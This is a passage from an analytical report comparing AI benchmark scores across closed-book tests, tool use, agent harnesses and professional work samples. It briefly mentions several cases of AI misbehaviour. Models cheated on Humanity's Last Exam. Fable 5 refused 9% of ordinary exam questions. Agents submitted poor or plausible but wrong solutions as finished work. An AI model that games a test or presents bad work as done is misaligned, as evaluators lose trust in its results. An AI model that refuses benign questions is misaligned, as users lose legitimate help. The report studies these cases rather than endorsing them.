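| GDPval | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| AA-Omniscience | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| HLE | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
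| CritPt | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

GPQA can help rank models for agentic work despite its loading of 0.01 on the agentic factor, but only because academic and agentic ability are correlated. Zhu's method allows the factors to correlate, and they do so strongly. A loading is the weight of one factor when the others stay fixed, which is also why Terminal-Bench can have one above 1. GPQA's 0.01 therefore means that if we already know a model's level on the other two factors, knowing its agentic level as well does not help us predict its GPQA score.

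Surprisingly, AA-Omniscience belongs with the agentic benchmarks, even though it is a closed-book test of broad knowledge. Whether a test allows tools evidently doesn't determine which tests it resembles. The reason may be that AA-Omniscience subtracts marks for wrong answers, so a model scores well partly by recognising gaps in its knowledge, which an agent also needs to do. This is a guess, though it fits the FACTS results, where models' tendency to decline questions carried over to search much better than their accuracy did. A penalised score is not a pure measure of recall. Anthropic reports that on closed-book factual questions Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones, so its net score is slightly lower.

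All of these loadings are tentative, because Zhu's own rule supported one factor rather than three and the plausible range for GDPval's loading is 0.44 to 0.99.

### Predicting scores on economic benchmarks

Zhu also hid the scores on each economic benchmark in turn and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. Their plain average explained 77% of the variance, with a typical error of about half a standard deviation. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81% with linear prediction methods, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees.

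Four of the eleven benchmarks averaged to predict GDPval are agentic tests (the other three economic benchmarks and a harder version of Terminal-Bench), so the 77% does not show how well closed-book tests predict economic scores. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it. The study also uses only leaderboard scores, predicting one column from the others, so it does not show whether GDPval scores predict work that clients accept.

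Release timing and model scale alone explained 46% of the variance. A buyer can look up a release date for free, so the benchmarks are useful only for what they add to this baseline. They add a good deal, but less than one would think from the 77% figure alone.

Some models' GDPval scores were far from the prediction. Grok 4.3, run without reasoning, scored more than a standard deviation higher than its other scores implied. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models that scored lower than predicted.

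### Size, and tests that resemble each other

Like release date, model size can make tests look more closely related than they are. Zhu reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests across 591 models. The general factor they derived from those scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values).

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns argues that model size predicts scores so well that an ordinary factor analysis measures size instead of ability. On a leaderboard of open models, according to Zhu's summary, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. When Kearns removed the part of the scores that size predicted, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and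 abilities produce scores with some error. This model predicted unseen benchmarks better than existing methods did.

A correlation of 0.48 between tests of models of equal size is still useful, but it is an average, and some pairs of tests correlate much more weakly, even when they seem to require the same skill. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 open models from six families on popular tests of common sense, and then on eight tasks that should require it, such as recognising sarcasm or tracking what a character in a story believes. All the tests and tasks were multiple-choice and none involved tools, so they were far more alike than an exam and a job are.

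The common-sense tests predicted only a few of the tasks. One test, WinoGrande, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the task on false beliefs, while several tests had negative correlations with a task on what speakers imply. On average, a model's rank on a test differed from its rank on a task by six places. If the rankings were unrelated, the average difference for 23 models would be 7.7 places, so the tests were not much better than chance. Some of the difference is noise, because one task had 31 questions and none had many more than 200.

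After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and scores on unrelated tests, no correlation was statistically significant. With only 23 models, that isn't strong evidence that no correlation remained. Even if a ranking works only because larger models are better, a buyer can still use it, except to choose between models of the same size.

Making a test resemble the job might improve it. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play workers in 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations and write requests they might send to a chatbot. Ten models answered the requests as plain chatbots, and another language model compared each answer with one from o3-mini. The rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's rankings for the same occupations. They predicted GDPval as well as or better than general benchmarks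 in most comparisons, though not all the differences were statistically significant.

This is the most direct evidence on whether a cheap restricted test can stand in for a test built from professional tasks. Wan and colleagues estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce and GDPval's more than $500,000. With a correlation of 0.67, the cheaper test would pick the better of two models about 74% of the time. But the comparison covered only ten models, so the true correlation for any one occupation could easily be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The ten also ranged from small, cheap models to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which should have made them fairly easy to rank.

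Some of the agreement may come from the form of the tests. When Wan and colleagues compared model rankings on artificial requests with rankings on real users' requests for the same 20 work activities, the average rank correlation was again 0.67. The average was 0.86 between artificial requests for two different sets of activities. The source of the requests seems to have affected the rankings more than the type of work did.

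A wrong ranking also matters less on jobs where the models differ little. The ten models differed most on requests for instruction or advice and hardly at all on keeping records, so a clinic that wants a model to maintain its records can probably ignore the ranking and choose on price.

### Six leading models on Humanity's Last Exam

Zhu's 96 configurations include both weak and strong models. A firm choosing among only the best models faces a harder problem, as shown by a table that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published with its V4 models in April 2026. The table includes HLE scores with and without tools for six leading models.

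| Model | HLE, no tools (rank) | HLE, with tools (rank) | Tool gain (points) | GDPval-AA rating (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% (1) | 51.6% (4) | 7.2 | 1314 (6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% (2) | 53.1% (2) | 13.1 | 1619 (2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% (3) | 52.0% (3) | 12.2 | 1674 (1) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 37.7% (4) | 48.2% (6) | 10.5 | 1554 (3) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.4% (5) | 54.0% (1) | 17.6 | 1482 (5) |
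| GLM-5.1 | 34.7% (6) | 50.4% (5) | 15.7 | 1535 (4) |

The rank correlation between the closed-book and with-tools HLE scores is 0.14 (the squared rank differences sum to 30, giving 1 − 180/210). The two scores agree on the order of eight of the 15 possible pairs of models, about what would be expected by chance (seven or eight). With tools, Kimi K2.6 rises from fifth place to first, and Gemini falls from first to fourth.

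HLE without tools has a rank correlation of only 0.03 with GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. The correlation is also 0.03 when models can use tools on HLE. Tools let a model search for answers to academic questions, but that is a different ability from producing a professional's report.

However, the 0.03 is so low mostly because of Gemini, which ranks first on HLE without tools and last on GDPval-AA. Without Gemini, the rank correlation with GDPval-AA is 0.80 for the closed-book score and −0.20 for the score with tools. Five models are too few to show that the closed-book score is the better predictor, and a change this large from removing one model shows how little a correlation among six can establish. Gemini's result agrees with Zhu's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse on GDPval than its other scores implied, although both may come from the same test runs.

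The rank correlation is much higher for another pair of tests in DeepSeek's table. SimpleQA-Verified, a closed-book test of short facts, has a rank correlation of 0.77 with BrowseComp, which requires search. This result is uncertain because four of the six models are within one point of each other on BrowseComp, so small chance differences could reorder them. Six models in random order would also reach 0.77 or more about 5% of the time.

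DeepSeek's own models, by contrast, rank in the same order on HLE with and without tools. The company reports both scores for V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, each at high and maximum reasoning effort. In descending order, the four score 37.7%, 34.8%, 34.5% and 29.4% without tools, and 48.2%, 45.1%, 44.7% and 40.3% with them, a gain of 10.2 to 10.9 points each. The four configurations also rank in the same order on SimpleQA-Verified and BrowseComp.

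### The effect of uneven tool gains

If one model leads another by three points without tools, the order flips only if the second gains over three points more from tools than the first. Whether the ranking changes therefore depends on how much the gains differ, not on how large they are. If tools added 30 points to every model's score, the closed-book scores would be 30 points below the open-tool scores but would still rank the models in the same order.

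This can be made exact. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the models' restricted scores, *g* the standard deviation of their tool gains, and *c* the correlation between restricted score and gain. Each open-tool score is a restricted score plus a gain, so the covariance of the restricted and open-tool scores is *s*² + *csg*, and the variance of the open-tool scores is *s*² + *g*² + 2*csg*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the restricted and open-tool scores:

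*r* = (*s* + *cg*)/√(*s*² + *g*² + 2*csg*)

If all models gain the same amount, *g* is zero and *r* is 1. If gains vary but are uncorrelated with the restricted score, *c* is zero and *r* is *s*/√(*s*² + *g*²), which falls as gains vary more relative to restricted scores.

For the six leading models, *s* is 3.1 points, *g* is 3.4 and *c* is −0.84, which gives an *r* of 0.15 when calculated from the unrounded values. This is a correlation between scores, but it is close to the rank correlation of 0.14. Restricted scores that are close together can still rank models much as open-tool scores do. Those of the four DeepSeek configurations are just as close (*s* is 3.0), but their gains hardly vary (*g* is 0.3), so *r* is above 0.99.

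The DeepSeek gains are probably so even because one company trained all four configurations in much the same way and gave them the same tools. Six models from six developers were trained differently and very likely had different tools. A closed-book score is therefore more trustworthy for choosing between versions of one developer's model than between competitors' models.

The −0.84 is weak evidence that tools help weaker models most, because the gain is calculated by subtracting the restricted score, so a high restricted score lowers it. If the six models' two sets of scores had the same spreads but were uncorrelated, *c* would be −0.86. Tools may still help weaker models most, since a model that already knows an answer gains nothing by looking it up. The formula breaks a low correlation into its components but doesn't identify its cause.

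### Newer models over a wider range

Developers have since published HLE scores with and without tools for stronger models. The table combines figures from R&D World, Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3*, and Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. R&D World collected its figures from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, and Unsloth's card is a copy of DeepSeek's card for its August 2026 release.

| Model | HLE, no tools | HLE, with tools | Tool gain (points) |
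|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.3% | 63.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 58.0% | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40.5% | 54.7% | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash-0731 | 37.8% | 51.5% | 13.7 |

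This time the rank correlation is 0.89, and the closed-book score puts 39 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the open-tool score. The standard deviation of the gains is 3.4 points, as it was in April, and their correlation with the restricted score is almost unchanged at −0.83. The standard deviation of the restricted scores has risen from 3.1 points to 6.9, and that alone raises *r* from 0.15 to 0.91.

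The two tables differ because of range restriction, which weakens a correlation when the scores being compared are close together. They don't contradict each other or show that closed-book testing got better or worse between April and August. Even in the newer table, the rank correlation between scores with and without tools is only 0.60 among the five models that score between 40% and 45% without tools. DeepSeek's August model is third of those five without tools and first with them. On these figures, a closed-book lead of ten points on HLE is fairly likely to hold when tools are allowed, but a lead of two or three points means very little.

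On HLE, a model's score with tools is easier to predict than its rank among close rivals. A straight line fitted to the ten models predicts a score with tools of about 30 points plus 0.6 times the score without. For April's six models, which were not used to fit the line, the predictions are off by 2.6 points on average and by about five at most. A buyer could have estimated how well April's models would score on HLE with tools, but still would not have known which was best. Even that estimate was possible only because other models had already been tested on HLE both with and without tools.

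### Different tools for different models

The gain from tools in these tables depends partly on the model and partly on who ran the test. Moonshot AI's card, DeepSeek's August card and R&D World all give Opus 4.8 the same two scores, 49.8% and 57.9%. Independent runs are unlikely to match to the decimal, so the developers are probably copying each other's published figures instead of testing rival models themselves. DeepSeek's April table also lists 53.1% for Opus 4.6, a figure Anthropic had already lowered to 53.0% in February after better software found three more instances of cheating.

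Each company's model may have had that company's own tools. According to the summary page *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview web search, page fetching and code execution, with up to three million tokens per question. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* describes another run capped at one million tokens. Meta gave one of its models a command line and a browser, blocked four websites and used o3-mini to grade the answers. Anthropic has used its own Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader and has a far longer blocklist. These differences could easily change a score by a few points, which is as large as the gap between most of the leading models.

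The question sets may differ as well. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes many leaderboards for excluding tools and often mixing scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only part. Some scores also combine answers from more than one model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions. Fable 5's score of 53.3% is "with fallback", meaning that Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused.

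These differences make the gains more uneven than they would be if one tester gave every model the same tools, which lowers the correlation. They cannot explain all of the reordering, but how much they do explain is unclear from published figures. The same problem affects an earlier comparison in *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, where Kimi K2 Thinking trails GPT-5 on HLE without tools (22.3% to 26.5%) but leads it with tools (44.9% to 41.7%). Artificial Analysis measured the scores without tools, while Kimi's developer supplied those with tools. Zhu's leaderboard avoids this problem by using one harness for every model, but that harness may suit some models badly.

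### Equal scores and fast progress

DeepSeek's August card also shows that models with nearly equal closed-book scores can perform very differently as agents when a company concentrates on agent training. Without tools, the April preview of V4-Pro scores 37.7% on HLE and the late-July V4-Flash scores 37.8%. With tools, their HLE scores are about three points apart. On DeepSWE, a test for coding agents, the V4-Pro preview scores 12.8% and V4-Flash scores 54.4%.

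The trend in scores without tools is just as misleading. Between the April preview and the August release, V4-Pro gained five points on HLE without tools, 12 with tools, and 50 on DeepSWE. Someone who followed only the HLE score without tools would have reported modest progress, even though the model went from failing most of DeepSWE's coding tasks to completing most of them.

Yet across all eight models on the card, HLE without tools has a rank correlation of 0.90 with DeepSWE, and HLE with tools does no better. The correlation is high because Fable 5 is near the top on every benchmark and the April previews are near the bottom. But no minimum score on HLE without tools separates the models that can complete half of the DeepSWE tasks from those that can't. V4-Flash can, with an HLE score of 37.8%, while GLM-5.2 scores 40.5% and can't.

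## Experiments that change the software around the model

Researchers measure how much a plain harness restricts a test that allows tools by swapping the harness while keeping the model and tasks the same.

In nearly every harness, the model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's context, and the loop repeats. An agent fixing a program that crashes on empty files might run the tests, read the error message, open the file named in it, change a line and run the tests again. Researchers use the name ReAct for a harness that does little more than run this loop.

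More elaborate harnesses add features to the loop. Some make the model write a plan before it acts. Some let it start sub-agents, which are copies of the model that do part of the job, such as searching a large body of code, and report back. Others have a copy of the model review the work and send it back if needed. Memory features save the model's notes and earlier reasoning, or replace an overlong conversation with a summary, which developers call compaction. All of these features use tokens and give the model more chances to make mistakes, so they don't necessarily make a harness better.

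### Claude Code and Codex against plainer harnesses

Anthropic built the coding harness Claude Code for its own models, and OpenAI built Codex for its own. In February 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared both with its general-purpose harnesses. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has about a 50% chance of completing.

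METR had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, a more elaborate METR harness. Before every action in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The harness then executes the highest-rated action. METR next ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which can start sub-agents, and GPT-5 in Codex, which is a simple loop with a better file editor. Both products come with much longer instructions, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

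To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR resampled its results many times and compared the time horizons in each resample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples, about what you would expect if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may be worse for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million in every harness, and the commercial harnesses might have needed more. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the limit, so METR repeated that test with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. METR also read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial harnesses did much worse, and corrected cases where the grading software had rejected right answers over stray spaces or line breaks.

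Some of the remaining failures came from behavior that suits a conversation with a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan and submitted its solution even though the last step had shown that the solution was poor.

METR notes that its setup for the two products was still rough and that a prompt telling the agents not to give up early might have helped. It adds that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for use with Codex, might have done better than the standard model. METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex would have more than doubled the time horizon, but a smaller improvement could still be large.

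The agents also worked unattended, whereas programmers using Claude Code or Codex often check the work as it proceeds. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that METR's plainer harnesses did not greatly understate what these two models could do alone, but much weaker evidence of how useful the products are to programmers.

### Gaps of up to 28 points on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each, in three harnesses:

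- a ReAct loop;
- a review harness, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor does the parts and a rater checks progress;
- a plan-first harness, in which the model writes a complete plan and then starts afresh to carry it out.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked last of three models in the loop but first in the review harness. Its score rose from 56% to 84%, while GPT-5.5's rose from about 76% to about 78% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's from about 69% to about 75%. GPT-5.5's scores in its best and worst harnesses were only six points apart.

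However, Opus's rise depends on how one counts attempts cut short by a software fault. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the test software could not read, which ended attempts by the Claude models, mostly in the two richer harnesses. The 84% score excludes those attempts. Counting them as wrong lowers it to about 70%, halves the 28-point gap and puts Opus last in both harnesses. That is unfair to Opus, but excluding them may overstate its score, because the fault arose when the software fetched web pages and the remaining attempts may have been on easier questions.

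The loop also had different tools from the other two harnesses. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor, which may partly explain its low scores. The plan-first and review harnesses had identical tools, yet Gemini scored 86.0% in the plan-first harness and 75.2% in the review harness. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, did worst in the plan-first harness on the easier questions, scoring 22.6%, 23 points below its best. So the harness can matter even when the tools are the same, and a harness that suits one model may be bad for another.

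Starace planned to leave the models' reasoning on but turned it off because of the cost. A separate planning step probably helps most when a model cannot reason at length before acting, so the gaps might be smaller with the settings people normally use.

Starace had also predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. With the faulty attempts left out, the gap on the easier questions fell as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so a tester can't assume that the gap will disappear as models improve.

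### Coding harnesses with similar scores

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. MiniMax's eight-point gap is borderline statistically significant, and the paper's own breakdown of failures implies a gap of ten points.

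The agents failed in different ways depending on the harness. In Goose they usually stopped when stuck. In OpenHands they sometimes submitted plausible but wrong solutions, and in OpenCode they more often ran out of time. A client would need to check work from OpenHands more carefully than work from OpenCode, even though their pass rates were the same.

Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio may be far too high, because Goose's count may omit tokens that the other harnesses include. Goose's total averages only about 750 tokens per step, although an agent normally rereads the whole conversation at every step.

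An older comparison shows a much larger effect on scores. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on it in a simple harness with a command line, Python and a file editor. The best public entry known to use the same model scored 62.2%. Such entries typically use more computing power on each problem and prompts written for the benchmark, such as instructions to isolate the bug, write a test and try again.

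Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores separately for simple and highly developed harnesses. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with a simple harness and 87% with a highly developed one on SWE-bench Verified, but 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. They suggest the gap was smaller on Cybench because people had put far less work into harnesses for it. If so, the gap partly reflects the amount of that work, and it can grow without any change to the model.

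### Why the gaps differ so much

The type of task probably explains part of the disagreement. A coding agent in a plain loop can run its program and see it fail, so a separate reviewer may add little. On GAIA, an agent that copies a date from the wrong page may get no sign of the mistake. Starace's data fit this explanation. On the harder questions, agents that hit a tool error reached the right answer 38% of the time in the loop, compared with 57% in the review harness.

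How much a model gains from a richer harness also depends on its training. Developers now train models to plan, check their work and recover from mistakes, whereas harnesses once had to make them do these things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, had less of this training than Opus 4.5, which did as well in ReAct as in Claude Code. Opus 4.7 is newer still, yet it gained a great deal from a richer harness. It was tested with its reasoning off, so it could not use all of its training.

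The studies also gave their agents very different budgets. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens, while METR allowed at least 8 million tokens. An agent with a small budget may run out before it can correct a mistake. A harness that makes several attempts and picks the best benefits from the extra computation as much as from its design.

There is therefore no standard correction for predicting a model's score with a better harness from its score with a plain one. Adding 28 points would have been about right for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified but far off for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks.

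### Whether models keep their order

The findings on rankings in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seem more encouraging. The study used results from eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations to test whether a subset of tasks could replace a full benchmark. Ndzomga excluded all the agents that used one harness, fitted a formula to the rest, and used it to predict the excluded agents' full scores from their results on the subset.

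The predictions explained 65% of the variance in scores, down from 90% when Ndzomga set aside one agent at a time. They still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, which is possible if the errors are similar for every agent.

Ndzomga's study supports rankings less strongly than it appears to, because it predicted each agent's rank from that agent's results on part of the same benchmark, in the same harness. It did not test whether models ranked in a tester's harness keep that order in a buyer's own software, which is what buyers usually need to know. Seven of the eight benchmarks also had results from only two harnesses.

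*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a case in which the models' ranking did change. On a customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet in one harness and came last of three models in another. Changing the harness moved a single model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, or four of the 15 tasks. Each task was attempted only once, so chance could account for much of the difference.

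Models with similar scores are hard to rank even when the harness stays the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that for many neighbouring models on agent leaderboards, the probability that one is really better than the other is close to a half. A new harness, like tools, can easily reorder such models if it helps some more than others.

### The ARC Prize dispute

In March 2026 the nonprofit ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with people. At first the official leaderboard did not allow purpose-built harnesses. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the intelligence people put into a harness for a particular task. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1%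 on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness lowered its models' scores. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. ChatGPT and Codex keep the reasoning and use compaction instead of deleting old moves. With those two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

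ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses separately. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it save notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize does not add code execution or web search by default, and it discloses any exceptions. Custom harnesses go on a separate community leaderboard.

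The rules also cap spending at $10,000 per run, but every GPT-6 Astra run listed in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cost more than $17,000. The table combines Astra's best scores from that page with the December results for three newer models in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
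| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The main argument for the Standard harness is that it keeps scores comparable, since a company can't raise its score by writing better software around the model. ARC Prize also wants to compare models with its human testers, who had no scratch pad or code interpreter, and it believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

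ARC Prize wanted to avoid the kind of results that custom harnesses produce. On its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, scores on the public games range from 5.2% to 100%, and most are self-reported. One of ARC Prize's own entries, which it calls the Human Intelligence Harness, scored 95.3%.

OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings that customers use. It has an interest in higher scores, but its diagnosis was specific and ARC Prize's own results support it. Even when every model uses the same interface, one that discards reasoning puts models trained to rely on that reasoning at a disadvantage. The original objection to custom harnesses also barely applies to the Provider Adapter, because retained reasoning and compaction add no human knowledge of the games.

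The Provider Adapter is the better guide to how well a product with these memory features will perform. The Standard harness is more useful to a buyer who plans to run several models through the same simple software. It also shows a clearer difference between the leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra is 20.5 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon in the Standard harness but only 2.5 ahead with the adapters, where both score close to the maximum.

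Comparing scores from different harnesses can easily lead readers to misjudge progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

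### What published papers leave out

ARC Prize labels each score with its harness, but academic papers often omit more basic details, according to *Frontier Lag*, an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor (2026). They used a language model to examine the abstracts of 18,574 papers that tested AI models in medicine, law, coding, education and science, and the full text of 4,766. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing. Of those on reasoning models, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

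Many of the models were also well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points below the best public model at the time of testing, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

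The true gap at the time of testing may be much smaller. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. For most of the others, Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. If they placed a test too late, they compared its model with rivals that did not yet exist. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful to use current models.

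The index compares models, so neither figure includes what a model loses when a researcher withholds its tools or uses a weak harness. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such losses could combine. If a test falls short in nine ways and each leaves 95% of performance, 63% remains, or 39% if each leaves 90%. They acknowledge that this assumes the losses are independent. In the gpt-oss results they were not, since longer reasoning partly made up for missing Python.

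## Simulated work: tests built from professional tasks

Most of the tests described so far consist of tasks that nobody would pay for, such as answering exam questions or solving puzzles. A work sample instead gives the model a job that a professional has done or might do, usually with files and software.

### Four work samples

OpenAI built GDPval from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. It chose 44 occupations done largely on computers, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each. One task is to prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet, as an account manager at a medical equipment maker would, following international standards that the model is expected to find online. The tasks take a human seven hours on average, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. Experts compare the model's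 work with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses jobs that clients paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork and took them a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of it. Three evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

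*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) presents a test made by Mercor, a company that sells evaluations and training data. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created the tasks, such as deciding whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The agent works in a simulated office full of files, and a language model checks the result against a rubric.

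*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from projects that experts had already completed. The agent works on a virtual computer with the software used in that profession, using a mouse, keyboard or command line. Scripts compare its output with a hidden reference. Often the output must first meet a basic requirement. For example, a cutting path for a machine tool scores zero if it would make the tool collide with something, even if the rest of the path is accurate.

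| Test | Tasks | Human time | Web access | Judge | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, written by experts | 7 hours | Yes | Human experts | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| RLI | 240 past freelance projects | 29 hours | Yes | Human evaluators | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| APEX-Agents | 480, written by experts | 2 hours | No | Language model | 82.4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490, mostly past projects | Hours to weeks | Yes | Mostly scripts | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

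These top scores measure different things and come from different months. The GDPval figure dates from February 2026 and consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. Counting ties can narrow the gap between models. GPT-5.2 Pro led another setting of GPT-5.2 by ten points on wins alone but by only three when ties counted. OpenAI's September launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives scores on several professional benchmarks but not on GDPval. The GDPval-AA ratings that Artificial Analysis publishes are newer, but a language model produces them by comparing one AI's work with another's, so they can rank models but can't show how often a model matches a professional.

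The best score on APEX-Agents was 24.0% in January. Mercor later reported 43.5% in *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*, and it now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%. Mercor revised the benchmark in September, which may account for some of the rise.

Scores on Agents' Last Exam can report either the average mark with partial credit or the share of tasks completed fully, which is what a client who needs a finished job would care about. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra 59.3%. An archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, lists the same 59.3% as Astra's average mark and shows that it fully completed only 34.2% of tasks.

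### The same models on closed-book tests

Three models have mid-2026 scores on HLE without tools and on two of the work samples. The RLI scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last column gives the share of tasks each model fully completed in its maker's coding harness.

| Model | HLE, no tools | RLI | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
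| Claude Fable 5 | 53.3% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 6.3% | 24.0% |

The closed-book scores are very poor predictors of how high the models score on the other tests. They also don't reflect the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on freelance work, where Fable 5 succeeds almost twice as often. HLE and RLI rank the three models in the same order, but two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. GPT-5.5 ranks first on Agents' Last Exam, though it leads Fable 5 by about three tasks.

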